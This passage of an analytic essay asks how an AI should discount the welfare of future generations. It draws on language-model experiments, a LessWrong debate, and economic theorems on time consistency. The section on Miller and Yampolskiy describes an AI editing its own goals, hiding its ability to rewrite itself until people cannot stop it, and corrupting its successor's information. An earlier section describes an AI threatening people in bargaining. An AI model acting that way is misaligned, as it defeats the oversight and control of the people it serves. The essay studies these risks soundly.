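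The low rates do not seem to reflect a settled preference. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering, a small model, Qwen3-4B, became less patient and a somewhat larger one became more patient. They also offered Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive before it, but the model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. But several leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered correctly at least 95% of the time.

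Engineers can also change the preference directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern of numbers to Qwen3-4B's internal activity, which multiplied the odds that the model would favour the long-term option by about 3.4. A designer might therefore be able to adjust a model that discounts too steeply, at least on the kind of question tested.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later (around $25, $55 or $85). A consistent discounter should choose the later sum more often as it grows and less often as the delay lengthens. Most of the models, including several that reason before they answer, did not follow this pattern, so their choices do not yield a discount rate, either exponential or hyperbolic.

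Even an orderly answer from a model may not express a preference. In an exchange reported in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between a few cents soon and 20 cents in four weeks. When asked how it had decided, it replied that it had no use for money and had estimated a discount rate typical of people in such experiments. Models do not always explain their answers accurately, but if this explanation was right, the question tested the model's knowledge of human impatience.

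### Language models and later people

Even if models answered perfectly, their discount rate for money would not be δ, because it would also reflect interest and growth. In these tests, the same recipient would get either payment, so the choice involves no later generation.

People who discount money more steeply also tend to discount lives more steeply. In the American national survey, the median discount rate over five years was 20% for a lottery prize and 16.8% for lives, and people who always took the prize at once had higher discount rates for lives. There is no strong reason to expect the same correlation in a language model, which might answer the question about money as a finance textbook would and the question about lives as an ethics textbook would.

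Some tests that don't use money come closer to the subject. *Right vs. Right* (2024) gave models dilemmas between two defensible values and found that they favoured long-term over short-term interests in 84% of cases. The long-term interest in such a dilemma may be the same person's interest a few years later, so this is weak evidence about discounting across generations. The wording mattered here too. Three leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, gave the same answer to all four versions of a question only 60% to 80% of the time.

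*Story Imprinting* (2026) asks models directly about future generations and uses another model, GPT-4.1, to label the answers as longtermist or neartermist. An answer counts as neartermist if it gives people alive now and soon much more moral weight than people in the far future. It also counts if it claims that long-term predictions are too unreliable to act on, or that longtermist policies threaten democracy. Someone with a pure discount rate of zero could believe both claims, so a model can give many neartermist answers without discounting later welfare at all.

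An existing method could measure a model's discount rate for lives. *Utility Engineering* had models compare different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated how many lives in one country they treated as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference it might deny if asked directly. Using the same method to compare lives in 2026 and 2126 instead of countries would give a number to set beside the median American's 45 lives, and repeating it for several dates would show whether the discount rate was constant.

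## Should the AI copy the discounting of people now alive?

A solicitor who draws up a will acts for the client, and if the client wants to leave her grandchildren nothing, the solicitor writes the will that way. The trustee of a family trust acts for all the beneficiaries, often including people not yet born, and is not allowed to give the whole fund to the grandmother just because she would like to spend it. The solicitor and the trustee may know equally well how much she cares about her grandchildren, but they treat the grandchildren differently because they act for different people.

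An AI can learn something about what living people want by measuring how steeply they discount, but this doesn't determine whether the AI should act for them alone or also for people who will live later.

### The case for copying

Perplexed's main reason for copying living people's discounting was loyalty to human values, including the messy ones. If people in 2100 would rather improve their own hospitals than build a reserve for 2400, an AI that builds the reserve anyway overrules the people it serves. A designer who makes an AI discount the future less than the public does also has to explain who made that choice.

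Loyalty, like a parent's favouritism, is a weaker reason for a decision that injures somebody else. The AI would injure others if it let the waste store leak.

Another LessWrong commenter argued that the builders of a powerful AI need to include other people's wishes only if those people can pressure them, and that only living people can do so, for example by voting against the project or sabotaging it. If living people care about later generations, the AI can learn that from the living.

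This explains how the builders could leave later people out without consequences to themselves, but not why they would be right to. The same argument would justify leaving out infants and giving little weight to weak countries. Another contributor suggested that an AI might have to weight people's wishes by geopolitical power if the major powers got involved, and Yudkowsky strongly opposed any unequal weighting. Anyone who agrees with him about weak countries needs another reason to leave out the people of 2200.

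Perplexed also argued that an AI whose discount rate differed from people's could use the difference against them in bargaining. People's wishes will change, so they will need a way to get the AI to do things its designers never planned, and Perplexed expected them to do this partly by trading with it. If the AI discounted human welfare faster than people do, it could threaten them with a horrible future that it would hardly mind. If it discounted more slowly, it could threaten to delay the things they want.

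An AI that discounts at a different rate from people can make threats that are worse for them than for itself. Suppose people discount at 2% a year and the AI at 5%. The AI threatens to let 100 units of harm happen in fifty years unless people give in. Valued today, that harm is a loss of 37 units to people but only 9 to the AI. If the AI instead discounts at 0.5%, it can threaten to delay an immediate benefit of 100 units by ten years, which is a loss of 18 units to people and 5 to the AI. When both discount at 2%, either threat is as bad for the AI as for people.

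Matching the rates removes this advantage only if the AI cares about human welfare as much as people do. If it cares a tenth as much, and would rather have more computers, it would lose little by carrying out its threats, whatever its discount rate. The AI also can't match everyone's rate, because surveys find that people's rates differ widely. Tim Tyler, the participant who had objected to building in a discount rate, thought that bargaining was the wrong way to control a powerful machine. He expected the machine to have all the bargaining power soon, so he thought designers should make it want the right things from the start.

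Perplexed wanted the AI to discount its own rewards much more steeply, so that it would not annoy people now as part of a long plan to earn more praise later. This is separate from discounting human welfare, since a designer could make an AI impatient for praise and still have it give full weight to the welfare of people living in 2200.

### The case against copying

Tyler believed that machines should make up for human short-sightedness. He imagined an ethics graduate complaining that a computer at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, was looking three months ahead, further than a typical human looks. If the graduate wanted it to look less far ahead to reflect human values better, Tyler thought someone should tell him he was being an idiot. Tyler said that governments already do a lot of harm by looking no further than election day, and that machines could help stop this.

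The weather office example proves less than Tyler wanted, because forecasting a storm doesn't determine how much it matters. An AI could predict the leak in 2200 perfectly and still give it a weight of 0.14. The example is a good reason not to copy the limits of human foresight, but Perplexed had not proposed that. Governments are a better example, but an AI could improve on governments without being more patient than voters. Many voters care about the next thirty years, so an AI that copied their discounting would look well past the next election.

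A later LessWrong reader asked why CEV should start only from the wishes of people now alive, and not also from those of past and future people. Replying that living people care about their descendants doesn't answer the question because, as the reader pointed out, that reply assumes later people matter only as far as the living value them.

One commenter replied that the starting point would make no difference, since a good enough extrapolation would reach the same result from the ancient Greeks as from us. Another doubted this and thought modern Westerners would probably hate a world built on the extrapolated wishes of Europeans from 1300. Even if most values would converge, Perplexed's now pointers could remain, in which case an AI that started from the people of 2100 would favour 2100 and one that started from the people of 2200 would favour 2200.

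The AI can count future people's welfare without first finding out all their wishes. Those wishes are hard to learn, because nobody can study people who don't exist yet, and the AI's own decisions will affect who they are and what they want. But it can still work out that they would rather not be poisoned.

### Giving children a weight of their own

Suppose there are only two generations, parents with welfare u₀ and children with welfare u₁. The parents care about their own welfare and, to a degree β, about their children's, so they value

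u₀ + βu₁

An AI that acts only for the parents maximises this sum. Now suppose it also counts the children in their own right, with a weight m. It then maximises

u₀ + βu₁ + mu₁ = u₀ + (β + m)u₁

Since β + m is larger than β, the AI discounts less than the parents do. If β is 0.5 and a generation lasts thirty years, the parents discount at 2.3% a year. They would refuse to give up 10 units of welfare to repair a sea wall that will save their children 16 units, because they value those 16 at 8. An AI with an m of 0.2 values them at 11.2 and would repair the wall. It has the same forecast as the parents and respects their concern for their children, but it also gives weight to the children's own interest in the repair.

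*Inequality and social discounting* (Farhi and Werning, 2007) studies this direct weight in a model with many generations. Each family's needs vary by chance, and the planner can't observe them. To stop families exaggerating their needs, the planner lets them consume more now only if they accept less later, and their descendants bear part of that reduction. If only the first generation has direct weight, the efficient plan makes inequality grow without limit and drives each family's consumption towards zero. If later generations also have some direct weight, families that have fallen behind tend to recover, and the distribution of consumption becomes stable.

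An AI that always acted for the generation alive at its launch could follow the harsher plan. Perplexed's AI would be less likely to, because it would act for each new generation in turn and have no reason to keep penalising people for what their great-grandparents consumed.

### Does this count the children twice?

In the sum above, a child's welfare counts once in its own right and again through the parents' love, while an orphan's counts only once. If the AI had one dose of medicine for two equally ill children, it would give the dose to the one with loving parents.

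Some economists, including Peter Hammond, James Mirrlees and Robin Boadway, would therefore leave altruistic preferences out of the sum (cited in Feng and Ke, 2018, *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*). Eden cites similar arguments by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin and others, who object most strongly to counting preferences that express a moral concern. If a man supports famine relief because he thinks hungry people have a claim to food, his support is a judgement about their claim, and adding it to the claim itself counts the same thing twice.

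The economist Debraj Ray replies that parents feel real pleasure when their children are happy and real pain when they suffer. His point is convincing for a mother whose son is ill, but much less so for the waste store, since hardly anyone alive in 2100 will live to grieve in 2200. Most of what people in 2100 feel about victims a century later is probably moral concern, which is what Dworkin and the others most want to leave out.

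The next table gives the total weight on the children and the yearly discount rate it implies when β is 0.5 and a generation lasts thirty years.

| Direct weight on children (m) | Parents' love counted | Parents' love left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 (2.3%) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 (1.2%) | 0.2 (5.5%) |
| 0.5 | 1.0 (0%) | 0.5 (2.3%) |
| 1 | 1.5 (−1.3%) | 1.0 (0%) |

If the AI leaves out the parents' love, it is no longer certain to be more patient than they are. With an m of 0.2, it discounts more than twice as steeply as they do. But an AI that counts both generations equally (m = 1) never discounts the children's welfare, whichever side is right about double counting.

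The objection is most serious for an AI that acts only for people now alive. Its m is zero, so if it also had to ignore altruistic preferences, it would give the children no weight. Anyone who wants the AI to copy living people's discounting therefore has to reject the objection.

Counting parents' love matters much less if the AI also counts the love that earlier generations felt for the people now alive. Eden estimates the remaining effect from past and projected world population, assuming that people give a child's lifetime welfare 0.067 times the weight of their own. At any distance up to a thousand years, altruism changes the yearly discount rate by at most 0.01 percentage points if the planner does not itself discount, and by at most 0.15 points if it discounts at 10% a year.

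The effect is larger at first if the planner ignores past generations, as an AI working for the living and their successors might. If the planner does no discounting of its own, the change is about 0.25 points over 25 years and 0.07 over a century. It shrinks because altruism makes each later generation count for about 7% more than the people now alive, and this one-time rise comes to less per year when it is spread over a longer period.

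The figure of 0.067, which comes partly from how many children people choose to have, seems low for a loving parent. If it were 0.5, the change over 25 years would be about 1.6 points, but it would still fade over longer periods. Eden also warns that altruism may matter more when a planner compares futures with different numbers of people.

### Copying people's choices may not serve even the living

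An AI that copies the discounting of people now alive could miss how those people will see things later in life, as well as how later generations will. A man who spends freely at 40 may regret it at 70. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The social discount rate*, allow for this kind of regret and conclude that policymakers should be more patient than private citizens.

Suppose a man of 40 gives his current welfare a weight of 1 and his welfare at 70 a weight of 0.6. At 70, he gives his current welfare a weight of 1 and his welfare at 40 a weight of 0.6, because it is over and he has to live on what is left. A policy that counts both views equally gives each age a total weight of 1.6, so it doesn't discount at all. If the policy gives his view at 70 a quarter of the weight of his view at 40, the totals are 1.15 for age 40 and 0.85 for age 70. His welfare at 70 then counts 0.74 times as much as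 his welfare at 40, which is more than the 0.6 he gave it at 40.

The conflict arises because he discounts his past as well as his future. If he applied the exponential formula backwards, at 70 he would give his welfare at 40 a weight of 1.67, and he would agree with his earlier choice.

People always decide how much to spend from the point of view of their younger selves, since by 70 it is too late to save at 40. Caplin and Leahy therefore describe private choices as the most short-sighted of the efficient plans, which are those that can't be made better from one point of view without becoming worse from another. An AI that learned a discount rate from people's behavior would copy this short-sightedness. That is a problem even if the AI acts only for people now alive, because the person it serves at 40 will later be 70. But the argument covers only a single lifetime, so it gives no reason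 to discount the welfare of people born in 2200 any less.

Copying can also fail when people care about one another's children. Suppose there are a thousand parents with one child each, and every parent gives their own child a weight of 0.5, every other child a weight of 0.001, and the other adults no weight. No parent would give up 1 unit to gain 1 unit for their own child. But if every parent gave up 1 unit and every child gained 1, each parent would value the children's gains at about 1.5, so all of them would favour the plan. An AI that copied how each family saves would use the weight of 0.5 and reject it. Eden cites recent work by Nesje that finds, more generally, that when people care about each other's children, society should discount at less than the market rate of interest, even if only living people's preferences count.

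### What if every generation agrees?

The two-generation example gives all parents the same β. Feng and Ke let people differ and ask which discount rates a planner can use without overriding everybody. In their model each person lives for one period and has one child, who inherits the parent's tastes and way of discounting. People care about what society provides in their own time and later. The planner discounts exponentially at one fixed rate.

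Economists usually require a planner to satisfy the Pareto condition, which means that if everybody prefers one plan to another, the planner must too. If "everybody" means only people now alive, and they are all willing to wreck the environment for their own benefit, the planner must let them. Under Feng and Ke's intergenerational Pareto condition, the planner has to agree only if everyone in the present and all later generations prefers the same plan. Feng and Ke also require the planner to give some weight to every person in every generation.

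They prove that such a planner must discount less than the most patient person does. For people whose discount rates change with distance in time, the theorem uses the rate they approach in the very long run. It assumes that nobody's rate rises with distance and that no one's tastes are simply a combination of other people's. If the planner's rate is below everyone's long-run rate, the planner can meet both requirements. If it is above even one person's, and the horizon is long enough, there are two plans where everyone in every generation prefers the first and the planner prefers the second.

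The reason is the same as in the two-generation example, but it now applies to each family separately. Suppose Ann cares only about forests and Bob only about roads, and the planner gives each of them a weight of 0.5. Ann gives the next generation's forests half the weight of her own, and Bob gives the next generation's roads 0.8 times the weight of his. Let B be the planner's weight on the next generation. To keep forests and roads in balance, the planner must give each of them 0.5B in that generation. Ann's concern supplies 0.25 for forests and Bob's supplies 0.4 for roads, so the direct weights on their children must make up the rest:

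- Ann's child: 0.5B − 0.25
- Bob's child: 0.5B − 0.4

The direct weights on Ann's child and Bob's child are both positive only if B is more than 0.8, Bob's own figure. If B is 0.7, the direct weight on Bob's child is −0.05, so the planner would count that child's welfare, in its own right, as bad. If B is 0.85, the weights are 0.175 for Ann's child and 0.025 for Bob's.

If Ann and Bob had the same tastes, the planner could put most of its weight on Ann, and B would only have to be above 0.5. So over a finite horizon, the least patient person sets the limit when tastes are identical, but the most patient person can set it if tastes differ even slightly. Feng and Ke argue that tastes differ, and that the theorem therefore supports discount rates near zero, like the one in Stern's review.

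That conclusion gives a lot of power to one very patient person, however many others disagree. In the American polls, about one respondent in ten had a negative discount rate. If an AI took those answers literally over a long but finite horizon, it would have to give later people more weight than the living. The theorem also assumes that the balance between forests and roads never changes. If it could shift towards roads, the planner could use Ann's rate for forests and Bob's for roads, and wouldn't need a single rate below both.

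The theorem also assumes, rather than proves, that later people should have a weight of their own. Economists have long disagreed about this. Feng and Ke list Ramsey, Amartya Sen and Arrow among those who would count later generations, and Otto Eckstein and Stephen Marglin among those who think a government should reflect only the preferences of people now alive.

### Which version of the proposal do these results damage?

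There is a problem with having the AI learn a discount rate from people now alive and apply it to everyone's welfare, present and future. An AI that adds up everyone's welfare already counts later people in their own right. If it also counts how much earlier people care about later people, it will be more patient than those earlier people, so it can't consistently use their rate.

Giving the AI a steep discount rate of its own would avoid this only up to a point. Suppose parents give their children's total satisfaction a weight of 0.5, and the AI gives each generation's satisfaction 0.3 times the weight of the one before. The next three generations then get combined weights of 0.8, 0.49 and 0.27. Each weight is a smaller fraction of the one before, but that fraction settles at 0.5, the parents' own figure. As Eden shows, the AI's own rate then doesn't affect the long-run discount rate. An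 AI that respects parents' concern for their children can't end up discounting distant generations more steeply than the parents do.

These results don't apply to the other version, in which the AI acts only for living people, because that version sets m to zero, which no theorem rules out. The AI would still have to do better for the living than copy their individual choices, because those choices leave out their later regrets and their concern for other people's children. It would also be serving the people of 2200 later, so it has the same conflict of interest as a solicitor who helps a grandmother empty her estate this year and expects to represent her grandchildren next year.

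## Does exponential discounting keep an AI's plans stable?

An AI that works for centuries will often be halfway through a project when its point of view changes, and it may then undo what it has done. The best formal argument for exponential discounting is that it prevents these reversals.

Hyperbolic weights of 1/(1+t), where t is the time from the present, reversed the earlier choice between saving ten people and saving eleven. The table shows when an AI with these weights would switch its choice between 10 units of welfare in year 10 and 11 units in year 11.

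| Date of judgement | 10 units in year 10 | 11 units in year 11 | The AI prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0.909 | 0.917 | 11 units |
| Year 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | neither |
| Year 2 | 1.111 | 1.100 | 10 units |
| Year 5 | 1.667 | 1.571 | 10 units |
| Year 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 units |

After only a year, the AI starts to prefer the 10 units, though it has learned nothing new. By year 10, it would wait another year only for more than 20 units. A year's delay matters much more to this AI when one of the benefits is immediate than when both are far away.

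With exponential discounting, the ratio between the discounted values of 10 units and 11 units a year later never changes. At 5% a year, the later benefit is always worth 1.048 times as much as the earlier one. An AI with a constant rate below 10% prefers the 11 units whenever it compares them, and one with a higher rate always prefers the 10.

The two options in the table are nearly equal in year 0, but weights taken from real people can reverse even a strong preference. In the American polls of the early 1990s, the median respondent treated one life today as equal to 11 lives in fifty years or 45 in a hundred. Suppose an AI with these weights holds a medical reserve in 2100 that can save either 100 people in 2150 or 1,000 people in 2200. In 2100 the first group counts as 9 present lives and the second as 22, so the AI plans to keep the reserve for 2200. In 2150 the first group counts as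 100 and the second, now fifty years away, as 91, so the AI uses the reserve to save the 100. With a constant annual discount rate, it would stick to one plan, saving the 1,000 if the rate was below 4.7% and the 100 if it was higher.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a spending plan will stick to it. A person might look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is near, or because it is his birthday. The birthday matters equally whenever he thinks about it, but nearness changes as the day approaches. Strotz proved that if nearness affects the weights given to future dates, the person will stick to the plan only if the weight at distance t is k^t for some constant k. This is the exponential formula with k equal to 1/(1+δ). In this case, which Strotz called harmony, the relative importance of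 1957 and 1958 is the same whether judged in 1956 or 1957.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Strotz's proof assumes that the same weights move forward with the present. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows how much depends on this assumption by separating three properties:

- Stationarity: on any one date, the choice between two benefits stays the same if both move equally far into the future.
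- Time invariance: the choice between benefits at given distances (one year ahead or two, say) is the same whatever the date of judgement. This is Perplexed's weak invariance.
- Time consistency: the choice between benefits in given calendar years is the same whatever the date of judgement.

Halevy proves that any two of these imply the third, so a rule can have all three, one or none, but never exactly two.

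| Rule | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, same for ever | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/(1+t), rolling date | no | yes | no |
| 1/(1+t), fixed date | no | no | yes |
| Constant rate at each date, but relearned from each generation | yes | no | no |

The last row is Perplexed's revised proposal, in which the AI takes its discount rate from the people it studies. Suppose people discount at 1% a year in 2100 and at 3% in 2150. In 2100 the AI prefers a sea wall that yields 12 units of welfare in 2160 to a hospital that yields 10 in 2150. In 2150 the wall's 12 units are worth 8.9, so the AI prefers the hospital. It would change its mind even if it had known in 2100 that the rate would rise. So the proposal loses the main formal advantage of exponential discounting, although the AI discounts exponentially in each decision.

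People's rates can drift much faster than that. Halevy asked 117 first-year students in Vancouver how much they would want in a week instead of $100 immediately, and how much in five weeks instead of $100 in four. Four weeks later he asked the second question again, when the $100 had become immediate. About 48% made consistent choices, or 60% if we ignore differences of a dollar. Of the 61 who were inconsistent, 25 had at first asked for the same amount in both choices, so they would have looked like exponential discounters if he had tested them only once. Only 12 fitted the usual explanation of inconsistency, in which the weights people give to different delays are not exponential but stay the same from month to month.

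Halevy suggests that some students ran short of cash in between. The amounts were small and the delays short, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people value later generations. But an AI that kept re-estimating its discount rate from people's choices about money could pick up changes like these and keep revising plans meant to last a century.

*Time consistency and stationarity* argues that consistency has some intuitive appeal and stationarity has none. In Strotz's example, a man wants champagne on his birthday rather than the day after, but has no such preference between two consecutive days a month later. Although this violates stationarity, his plans can still be stable because his preferences don't require him to change his mind as time passes.

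### Any curve will do if the date is fixed

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, work out which weights are consistent when an artificial agent may use a different set at every age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is consistent in every possible environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a constant α(k) such that

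d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

For an agent's plans to stay stable, its weights on the remaining dates must keep the same ratios to one another at every age. Suppose two rewards arrive at different times after age k, and their sizes are set so that the agent is indifferent between them at the start. If it isn't also indifferent at age k, a slight change to one of the rewards will make it prefer one at the start and the other at age k.

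If the evaluation date moves with the present, the weight on each future year changes as time passes. Plans then stay stable only if the relative weights of any two years stay the same, which requires a curve that falls by the same proportion every year. This is Strotz's result again. If the evaluation date is fixed, the weights never change, so any discount curve keeps plans stable. For example, suppose an AI launched in 2030 always uses 1/(1+t), with t counted in years from 2030. It always gives 2040 a weight of 1/11 and 2041 a weight of 1/12, so it still wants the 11 units when 2040 arrives.

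The same distinction applies to an AI that plans only a thousand years ahead. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts rewards only in the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward at any step, and that reward is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At each step it waits for the larger reward at the next, so it never collects anything. An AI with a rolling thousand-year horizon could postpone a project forever in the same way, if the benefit grew slightly with each year of delay. If its horizon were fixed at the year 3030, it would act by then. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason, though such an agent gives no weight to anything that happens afterwards.

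Small departures from consistency do limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, as the agent judges it at the start, cannot exceed a total based on how much its discount weights differ from one step to the next. Rounding errors are therefore harmless. But the total can grow with every step, and they construct a case in which the actual loss comes close to it. An AI whose weights drifted a little each year could end up far from its original plan after several centuries.

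Discounting from a fixed date is also unfair to later generations unless the curve is exponential. With weights of 1/(1+t), where t is years since 2030, one person in 2030 counts as much as 101 people in 2130, but one person in 2130 counts for slightly less than two people in 2230. The launch generation could refuse to give up one life to save a hundred people a century later, yet the AI would make the people of 2130 give up one life to save two. Even if the people of 2130 were as impatient as the launch generation, the AI would still discount from 2030. With a constant rate of 1%, one life counts as much as 2.7 lives a century later, whether that life is in 2030 or 2130.

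The case for exponential discounting therefore depends on wanting both stable plans and time invariance, which means that each generation discounts the welfare of its successors in the same way. Millner and Heal, in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that time invariance is often a bad requirement for a society's preferences, and that a group whose members disagree can keep its plans consistent over time without it.

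### An AI that rewrites its own weights

An AI given hyperbolic weights and a rolling date may not keep them. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. They point out that economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without contradiction and picks the one it ranks highest. An AI can do this on both Monday and Tuesday even if its rankings differ between the two days, so rationality in this sense doesn't guarantee consistency over time.

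They expect that an AGI whose preferences emerged unpredictably from its code would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But we can't infer much about which formulas will arise from how many are possible, and engineers who write a discount factor into an AI usually make it constant. The other route to inconsistency they describe, copying human preferences, is more plausible and is what Perplexed proposed.

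An inconsistent AI that could edit its own goals would have a reason to do so. If it discounts by 1/(1+t) today, it wants its later self to go on using today's weights, and it can arrange this by switching to

1/(1+t+m)

where m is the time since the switch. Ten years later, a benefit in the current year has a weight of 1/11 and one in the next year 1/12, just as they did on the day of the change. The AI has turned its rolling date into a fixed one. Whichever generation it was serving at that moment would then keep its privileged position for good, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should. An AI with a constant rate has no such reason to edit its weights.

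Miller and Yampolskiy list several reasons why an AI might not make the change. Its creators may have locked its goals, or it may be directly averse to altering them. It might delay because the change would take time from more urgent tasks. More worryingly, it might hide its ability to rewrite itself until people could no longer stop it.

The AI could also constrain its later self without changing its goals. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce that self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information it receives. The later self would know what its predecessor had wanted and that its predecessor had been better at making decisions, so it might follow the old plan for fear of doing worse on its own. In the example of the medical reserve, the AI of 2100 could hide the reserve's location from the AI of 2150. This is dangerous because, if an unforeseen epidemic broke out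 in 2150, the people then alive would depend on an AI that had deliberately made itself less competent.

The problem arises because the AI of 2100 has its own view of what should happen in 2150. Perplexed's AI weighs later welfare as the people of 2100 do, so it may have a reason to lock in their wishes before it has to serve anyone else. Designers could try to give the AI a different aim, which is for people at each date to get what they want at the time. Such an AI would have no reason to bind its successor, just as a good civil servant doesn't try to restrict what the next government can do.

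Miller and Yampolskiy note that the corrected formula depends on elapsed time, and that under relativity a clock runs slow if it moves very fast or sits near a large mass. Suppose an AI sends a copy of itself on a round trip at 90% of the speed of light. When the copy returns, 100 years have passed at home but only 44 on the ship. The AI at home now discounts the coming year by 1% and the copy by 2.2%, so they disagree about what to do next. An AI that objected to its own earlier instructions might even travel fast, or approach a black hole, to change how much time had passed for it.

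With exponential weights, the two copies would agree after the reunion, because a constant rate doesn't depend on how much time has passed. But during the trip, the travelling copy would still need to know whether to count Earth years or ship years. At 1% a year, people on Earth a century later have a weight of 0.37 by Earth's clock and 0.65 by the ship's. Designers could largely solve this by requiring the AI to use Earth's calendar, and the problem hardly matters for an AI that stays on Earth.

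### War with one's later selves

Yudkowsky thought that any discount curve other than an exponential would force an agent to "wage war" against its future selves. In his example, someone pays a dollar in 2008 to get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010, then pays another dollar in 2009 to switch back to B, wasting both dollars.

A commenter replied that having different goals at different times doesn't force you to fight your later self, any more than having different goals from your neighbour forces you to fight her. The two selves could bargain, or the earlier one could make a commitment that a third party would enforce. If the person in 2008 can foresee the switch, they have no reason to pay the first dollar.

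The reply is right about the dollars, and Strotz had already described both ways of coping. One is precommitment, in which people restrict their later choices, as he did by choosing to take his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter apply consistent planning to artificial agents by treating each later self as a separate player in a game, and they prove that there is always a set of choices from which no single self would want to depart. Their procrastinating agent can then wait one step and collect 2/3, because it knows that waiting any longer would leave it with nothing it cares about. However, the game can have more than one such solution, which they count as a further reason to avoid inconsistent weights.

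Even an AI that predicts its own actions perfectly can fail to carry out the plan it prefers. Everitt and colleagues call time inconsistency an artifact of bad planning, since an agent that changes its mind has wrongly predicted its own actions, but correct prediction can still leave the AI with a worse plan. Suppose the medical reserve does not exist yet, and to build it the AI must leave 15 people unsaved in 2100. If the reserve lasts until 2200, it is worth 22 present lives and the AI should build it. But the AI foresees that it will open the reserve in 2150, which makes it worth only 9, so it never builds the reserve. There is no conflict, yet the AI saves neither the 100 people nor the 1,000.

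In this case, a lock on the reserve would suit both selves. With the lock, the AI of 2100 would build the reserve, and the AI of 2150 would prefer a locked reserve for 2200 to none. Commitment seems more promising here than bargaining, because the earlier self can't punish a later one that breaks its word. But the earlier self can write the later one's code, which no neighbour can do to another, so the commenter's comparison with neighbours understates how one-sided the relationship could be.

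Strotz thought people precommit less often than we might expect because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have. Both are harder to predict over a century. A locked reserve couldn't help a million people who fell ill in 2150, so the lock would need exceptions, and a later version of the AI that wanted to spend the reserve would have a reason to interpret those exceptions broadly. An AI with a constant discount rate could leave the reserve unlocked and use it to respond to the emergency.

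### Consistency and the choice of rate

An AI that discounted welfare at 50% a year would never abandon a plan because of its discount weights, even though it would count 58 people ten years from now as about equal to one person today. If the weights were tied to calendar dates, a designer could even give everyone alive in the 2070s a weight of zero, and the AI's plans would still be consistent.

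Strotz saw a practical reason to discount at a constant rate. He argued that people who can't restrict their later choices will carry out only plans made with a constant rate. He supposed that most people are born with some other discount curve and that parents and society teach them to use a constant rate. But he wrote that the ethical issues "remain basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

Even a reasonable concern for the future can make plans inconsistent. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that people who look ahead properly should care about their overall well-being at each later date, including how they will then feel about their own future. They find that such people are necessarily time-inconsistent.

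The best moral argument for discounting has the same problem. In the earlier example, weights based on kinship level off at 1/500. An AI that always measured these weights from the current date would plan to save three people in year 330 instead of two in year 300, then save the two when year 300 came. A designer could prevent this reversal by applying the initial discount rate of about 2.3% a year forever. But people 500 years ahead would then have a weight of about 1/87,000 instead of 1/500, and kinship does not justify that reduction.

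A designer who wants both stability and the same rule for every generation needs a constant discount rate, but a rate of zero meets both requirements as well as any other.

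## Can one rate stand for people who disagree?

Any constant rate keeps an AI's plans stable, but the people it serves don't agree on one. Suppose that in 2100 the AI serves two people equally. Maya discounts later welfare at 1% a year and Tom at 5%. The average of their rates is 3%, which gives welfare in 2200 a weight of 0.05. But Maya gives it a weight of 0.37 and Tom 0.008, which average 0.19. The table averages their weights at several distances and shows the constant rate that would produce each average.

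| Years ahead | Maya (1%) | Tom (5%) | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate | Maya's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.952 | 0.971 | 3.0% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.760 | 2.8% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.087 | 0.348 | 2.1% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.7% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.0069 | almost 0 | 0.0035 | 1.1% | almost 100% |

Tom's weights fall so fast that after a century they hardly affect the average. From then on, the average is about half of Maya's weight and falls by 1% a year, as hers does. Tom's impatience then has the same effect as moving the distant future 70 years further away. The pair's average discount rate is 2.8% a year over ten years but 1.1% over five hundred, so no single exponential rate can represent them both.

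Impatient people can't prevent this by outnumbering patient ones. If 99 people share Tom's rate, Maya outweighs them combined on welfare more than 118 years ahead. If eight billion people share it, she outweighs them after about 590 years. About one in ten respondents in the American polls had negative rates, which have an even stronger effect. If a tenth of the population discounts at −1% a year, the average weight on welfare 230 years ahead is above 1, even if nobody else cares about welfare at that date.

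The equivalent rates also depend on what "equally" means. In the table, Maya and Tom both give welfare in 2100 a weight of 1, but Maya's weights for all years add up to 101 and Tom's to only 21. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) mentions another scale, on which everyone's weights have the same total. Maya then has only 17% of the combined weight in 2100, and the equivalent rates rise to 4.2% at ten years, 2.7% at a hundred and 1.4% at five hundred. Her weights are still larger than Tom's for years more than about 40 years ahead.

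### When the AI itself is unsure

The same arithmetic applies to a single decision-maker who thinks 1% and 5% are equally likely to be the right rate. The expected weight on welfare in 2200 is again 0.19.

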